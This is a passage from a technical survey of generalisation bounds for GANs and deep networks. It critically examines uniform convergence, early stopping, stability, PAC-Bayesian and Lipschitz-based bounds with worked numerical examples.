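A covering bound must hold for the worst network in its class, but training reaches only some of those networks and stops after a limited number of steps. Researchers have tried to use this fact in several ways. Some bounds follow training over time or measure how much one training example can change its outcome, while others average over random networks or limit how steeply a network's output can change. None of these bounds is non-vacuous for a GAN trained on images, and the only non-vacuous values are for synthetic data.

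### A class that training reaches can still be too large

The covering bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that sample means are close to true means for all functions in a class at once. If such a bound is vacuous, one can try to tighten it by removing functions that training never produces. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, remove as many functions as possible. They keep only the classifiers that the algorithm outputs on typical training sets, and construct problems where the bound is still nearly vacuous.

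Their main example is a linear classifier. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has a few signal coordinates, equal to $2yu$ for a fixed vector $u$ of length $1/\sqrt n$, and $k$ noise coordinates $\xi$. The noise is Gaussian with variance $32/k$ per coordinate and doesn't depend on the label. Starting from zero, one gradient step of size 1 per training example sets the signal weights to $2nu$ and the noise weights to $\sum_i y_i\xi_i$.

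The classifier is right when its score has the same sign as the label. On a new input, the score times the label is 4 plus a random term with standard deviation about $32\sqrt{n/k}$. For $n=1000$ and $k=1{,}024{,}000$, that standard deviation is 1, so the classifier errs on about one new input in 32,000. On a training example, the weights contain a copy of the example's own noise, which adds $\|\xi_i\|^2\approx32$ and brings the score times the label to about 36.

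Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the labels, lowers the result to about $4-32=-28$, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed training set is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound may exclude a fraction $\delta$ of all training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If $\delta\le\frac14$, some training set and its reversal both remain. The classifier trained on the first has a true error near 0 but an error of 1 on the second, so the bound must be close to 1.

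The same behaviour appeared in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ between about 4,000 and 65,000 examples. Moving each training point to the other sphere and changing its label gave an equally probable data set that the network misclassified completely.

Nagarajan and Kolter also trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to the number of training examples, $n$. The norm-based bound of Bartlett and colleagues grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, while the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. At those rates, 16 times as much data would multiply the bound by 6.6 and divide the error by 3.3. These runs used one example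 per training step, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

### Replies, and what carries over to GANs

These examples are consistent with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability in classification. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence may still fail to explain the success of one particular algorithm on one particular distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter limit their argument to two-sided bounds, which control deviations in both directions, and they don't rule out useful bounds for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

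Another reply is to apply uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained classifier. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters and a good bound. One then has to show that restoring the noise weights rarely changes its decisions on new data. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy developed this approach in 2020. It keeps uniform convergence as a step in the proof, but the second step needs information about the data that a covering number doesn't contain.

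The examples concern classification error, but the linear one looks different by the standards of a GAN. If the inputs labelled $+1$ are treated as real and those labelled $-1$ as generated, the difference between the two groups' mean scores is about 72 on the training set, 8 on new data and −56 on the reversed set. The training and reversed values both differ from the true value by 64. The uniform bound is therefore not too pessimistic for mean scores, because the function does overfit by that much, even though its classification error doesn't show it.

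There is a more general reason why the critique has less force for discriminators. Suppose that the generator has learned the true distribution, so that $\nu=\mu$. The discriminator's training objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\mu_n}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f],$$

and its maximum over the class is the sampling error $d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\mu_n)$ itself. Here training actively searches for the worst function, whereas a classifier has no reason to seek out the data set on which it fails. A discriminator that takes only a few steps may of course stay far from the maximum.

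The warning about norms does apply to GANs. Norm limits taken from a trained discriminator may grow with the sample size $n$ and cancel the factor $1/\sqrt n$. Spectral normalisation prevents this growth in the spectral norms it explicitly constrains, but it leaves the other norms in the bound nearly free.

### Early stopping in a GAN without a generator

Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, follow training over time. To isolate the discriminator's effect, they remove the generator and let training change the density $p_t$ of the generated distribution directly, at every point of the unit cube. This model allows the density to concentrate on the training points.

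The discriminator is an average over infinitely many ReLU neurons whose incoming weights are random and fixed. Training changes only their output weights $a$:

$$D(x)=\mathbb{E}_{v,b}\big[a(v,b)\max(0,v\cdot x+b)\big].$$

The norm $\|D\|_{\mathcal H}$ is the root mean square of $a$, and the objective is the usual difference of means minus $\|D\|_{\mathcal H}^2$. If the discriminator learns much faster than the density, one can assume that it is always at its maximum, for which there is a formula. Let $\kappa(x,x')$ be the average product of a neuron's outputs at $x$ and $x'$. Then

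$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p_t(x)=\int\kappa(x,x')\,d(\mu-\nu_t)(x').$$

Yang and E compare actual training, which uses $\hat\mu_n$, with an imaginary run that has the same starting point but uses the true distribution $\mu$. The sample changes the speed of the density by at most $C/\sqrt n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C=4\sqrt{2\log 2k}+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}$. The remaining terms only bring the two runs closer, so the runs are at most $Ct/\sqrt n$ apart after time $t$. This step still uses uniform convergence, but only over single neurons, which form a very small class.

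The imaginary run comes within $A/\sqrt t$ of the true density $p_\mu$, where $A=\|p_\mu-p_0\|_{\mathcal H}$ measures how far training has to go. Adding the two errors and converting to a Wasserstein distance gives

$$W_2(\mu,\nu_t)\le\sqrt k\left(\frac{A}{\sqrt t}+\frac{C\,t}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

Here $W_2$ is the version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances, and it is never smaller than $W$. If the trained density has negative values, the theorem applies to the nearest proper density. Unlike the covering bounds, this result includes the optimisation error, as the term $A/\sqrt t$. *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* describes that error as very difficult to estimate for practical GANs.

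Longer training reduces the first term and increases the second. The best stopping time grows like $n^{1/3}$, and the error at that time falls like $n^{-1/6}$. Halving this error takes 64 times as much data in any dimension, whereas halving the Wasserstein distance between a distribution and its sample takes $2^k$ times as much.

With unlimited training, the density instead converges to the training sample, but this happens late. The error can be split into patterns that $\kappa$ multiplies by a constant $\lambda$, and each pattern shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$. Training removes 95% of a pattern by time 30 if $\lambda=0.1$, and by time 3,000 if $\lambda=0.001$. Broad features have large multipliers. The isolated peaks that distinguish a sample from a smooth density consist mostly of fine detail, which has small multipliers, so training fits them last.

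Yang and E also let both players learn at the same speed and replace the penalty on $a$ with a penalty on the discriminator's average squared output. This penalty is too weak to stop a discriminator trained to its maximum from putting ever taller and narrower spikes on the training points, which could make the objective infinite. Simultaneous training with early stopping avoids this problem, but the guaranteed rate is slower, at $n^{-1/8}$, so halving the error takes 256 times as much data.

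They also prove that such a discriminator must train for longer than order $n^{1-2/k}$ to approximate the best function with Lipschitz constant 1. In high dimension this time is almost proportional to $n$, far beyond the stopping time of order $n^{1/3}$. They regard the delay as helpful, because the best Lipschitz function favours memorisation.

### How large the early-stopping bound is

The rate doesn't depend on the dimension, but the distance $A$ can. For images with $k=3072$, a sample of 50,000, 95% confidence and the optimistic value $A=1$, the bound at the best stopping time is $0.84\sqrt k$. A generator that always returned the same mid-grey image would do better than this, since no point of the cube is further than $0.5\sqrt k$ from the centre. The bound falls below $0.5\sqrt k$ only when $n$ exceeds about $1.1\,A^4$ million.

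For images, $A$ is likely to be enormous. Suppose that training starts from the uniform density and that the data fill a region covering half the range of every coordinate. The region's volume is $2^{-3072}$, so the data's density there is $2^{3072}$ times the uniform density. This makes $A$ at least about $10^{462}$, and the required sample is larger than $10^{1{,}850}$. Yang and E's theorem allows other starting densities, and a suitable one would make $A$ small, but choosing it would require knowing roughly where the images lie. The bound therefore avoids the curse of dimensionality only for distributions that are close to the starting point in this norm.

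The proof is also difficult to extend to a real generator, because it needs a convex problem and the generator's objective is generally not convex. The gradient that the generator receives from the sample still differs from the ideal one by order $1/\sqrt n$, which suggests the same gap of order $t/\sqrt n$. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) restates the result and adds that when there is a generator, both networks damp the sampling error.

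Real training partly matches this model. The GANs of Karras and colleagues also got worse after a turning point, which came later with more data. But the small GANs of Majhi and Bagchi did not reach the model's final stage, complete memorisation, possibly because a real generator cannot place its density freely at every point.

### Replacing one training example

Ji and colleagues bound the generalisation gap by measuring how sensitive training is to single examples. They compare two training runs that use the same random choices but differ in one real example and one noise sample. If the discriminator's score for any given real image differs between the runs by at most $\varepsilon_f$ on average, and its score for the output from any given noise input by at most $\varepsilon_g$, then the expected gap is at most $\varepsilon_f+\varepsilon_g$. A training example differs from a fresh one only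 in having been used in training, so replacing it in the training set turns its training score into a test score, and by assumption this changes the score only slightly.

The gap here is the difference between the training and true values of the trained discriminator's objective, without a supremum over the discriminator class. The stated bound limits how much the true value exceeds the training value, but the proof also covers the reverse. The reverse direction is relevant to overfitting because an overfitted discriminator's objective is higher on the training data.

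To find the sensitivities, they track the distances between the two runs' parameters. The step at time $t$ has size $\eta_t$. It uses the replaced real example with probability $1/n$ and the replaced noise sample with probability $1/m$, and the runs can then move apart by an amount proportional to $\eta_t$. Otherwise both runs use the same data, but they start from different parameters, so their gradients differ a little. Each network's gradient depends on the other network, and a difference in one therefore spreads to the other. If $\delta_t$ combines both differences, the recursion has the form

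$$\delta_{t+1}\le(1+\beta\eta_t)\,\delta_t+a\,\eta_t\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right),$$

where $\beta$ depends on how quickly the gradients change and $a$ on how large they are. With step sizes $\eta_t=c/(t\log t)$ and $c\le1/\beta$, Theorem 3 concludes that after $T$ steps the expected gap is at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)\log T .$$

The printed constant interchanges two Lipschitz constants and omits a factor that depends on the smoothness of the networks, but correcting these errors does not change the dependence on $n$, $m$ and $T$. The bound decreases faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of the covering bounds and allows many passes over the data. With 50,000 examples, fresh noise and 100,000 steps, $(\log T)/n$ is 0.00023.

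Most of this success comes from the step size. Every gradient has bounded length, so the sum of the step sizes limits how far the parameters can move. For $c/(t\log t)$, this sum grows like $\log\log T$. The table starts at $t=2$, the first value at which the formula is defined.

| Steps up to $T$ | Sum of step sizes | Equivalent number of steps at the initial size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2.32\,c$ | 3.2 |
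| 10,000 | $3.02\,c$ | 4.2 |
| 1,000,000 | $3.42\,c$ | 4.7 |

A million steps can therefore move the parameters no further than about five steps at the initial size. By $t=10$, the step sizes add up to half their total over 100,000 steps. An untrained GAN has an expected gap of zero because its weights are chosen without using the data. The trained networks stay close to their initial weights, so a small gap is unsurprising.

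With a constant step size, the recursion allows the difference to grow like $e^{\beta\eta T}$. Even for $\beta\eta=0.001$, this factor is about $10^{43}$ after 100,000 steps, which makes the bound vacuous. Ji and colleagues took the learning rate and optimiser for their DCGAN experiments from an existing program, so the measured gaps of 0.03 to 0.06 don't test the theorem's schedule. The theorem also assumes that gradients change smoothly with the weights and inputs, an assumption that fails for ReLU networks.

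Differential privacy guarantees stability, because replacing one training example can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$. For discriminator scores between 0 and 1, each expected score then changes by at most $e^\epsilon-1$, which is 0.105 for $\epsilon=0.1$. *Generalization in Generative Adversarial Networks* uses this stability to bound a GAN's generalisation gap. It also tests trained GANs with membership attacks, which try to determine whether a particular image was in the training set. The guarantee applies only to GANs trained with a differentially private algorithm, so it does not cover ordinary GAN training.

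### Averaging over random networks

PAC-Bayesian bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") concern a network drawn at random. Before seeing the data, one fixes a probability distribution $\pi$ over networks, called the prior. Training produces another distribution $\rho$, the posterior. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard version of the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average true loss under $\rho$ exceeds the average sample loss by at most

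$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The bound holds for every posterior at once. If $\pi$ gives equal probability to $N$ functions and $\rho$ always selects one of them, the divergence is $\log N$, and the bound is almost the same as the one for a finite class. A posterior spread over many networks can have a much smaller divergence.

For example, let the prior be Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ on every weight, centred on the initial weights, and let the posterior be the same noise centred on the trained weights. The divergence is then $a^2/(2s^2)$, where $a$ is the distance between the two sets of weights. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a gap of 0.1 requires $a\le44.5\,s$. In a network with 1.8 million weights, as in the numerical comparison of the covering bounds, a typical weight can then change by only 3% of $s$ during training. The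 trained network would have to keep working with noise on every weight about 30 times as large as this typical change.

In *Statistical Guarantees for Variational Autoencoders using PAC-Bayesian Theory*, Mbacke, Clerc and Germain (2023) apply this approach to the reconstruction error of variational autoencoders. Earlier that year, they extended it to GANs, with bounds for the Wasserstein and total variation distances. One of the Wasserstein bounds assumes that the data lie in a bounded region, and another uses dimensionality reduction. The results apply to Wasserstein GANs and to energy-based GANs, whose discriminators assign an energy to each image, and suggest new training objectives for both.

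Their numerical bounds for Wasserstein GANs were non-vacuous on synthetic datasets, which no other approach in this section has achieved. These results don't show whether the bounds would also be non-vacuous for image GANs, which have far more weights and much higher-dimensional data.

The critique of uniform convergence also applies to PAC-Bayesian bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter show that these bounds are nearly vacuous in their examples too, although theorists usually state them in one direction only. More recent work has moved towards other generators. *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models* (2025) gives an information-theoretic analysis of variational autoencoders and diffusion models, but not of GANs.

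### Bounds from Lipschitz constants

Than and Vu (2021), in *Generalization of GANs and overparameterized models under Lipschitz continuity*, cover the data space instead of the class of networks. Their bounds apply to each particular discriminator or generator, and they offer these bounds as an explanation for the success of gradient penalties, spectral normalisation and dropout. They also conclude that GANs trained with dropout or spectral normalisation can generalise without the curse of dimensionality.

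The basic argument divides the data space into small cells of diameter $r$. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $K$ in its input, it varies by at most $Kr$ within a cell. The sample therefore only has to put about the right share of points in each cell. With $N$ cells, the total error in these shares is of order $\sqrt{N/n}$, and in dimension $k$ the number of cells grows like $r^{-k}$. Up to constants, the gap is at most

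$$Kr+\sqrt{\frac{r^{-k}}{n}} .$$

For $K=1$, the best choice of $r$ gives a bound of order $n^{-1/(k+2)}$, the same rate as a single cover of all Lipschitz functions gives. With 50,000 images of dimension 3,072, this rate is 0.996 before constants. Than and Vu acknowledge that their general bound suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

They avoid this problem by making $K$ shrink as the network gets deeper. If every layer multiplies distances by at most some factor below 1, a depth proportional to $\log n$ makes $K$ smaller than any chosen power of $1/n$. They point out that this depth is modest, comparable with the 8 layers of AlexNet or the 18 of StyleGAN's generator.

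Such a network, however, hardly responds to its input. With a factor of ½ per layer, 8 layers reduce $K$ to $1/256$, which is below $1/\sqrt n$ for 50,000 examples. Any two inputs in the unit ball are at most 2 apart, so their scores differ by at most 0.008. The gap is then tiny for any sample, but so is the largest distance the discriminator can measure between any two distributions. Scaling its outputs back up would enlarge the gap by the same factor.

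Common practice doesn't ensure the assumption. Spectral normalisation is designed to give each layer a norm of 1, not less, and its usual form for convolutions allows the true norm to be larger. Dropout would shrink the average signal by switching off neurons, but standard implementations scale up the remaining ones to keep that average unchanged. With a factor of 1 per layer, extra depth no longer reduces $K$, and the bound returns to the rate $n^{-1/(k+2)}$.
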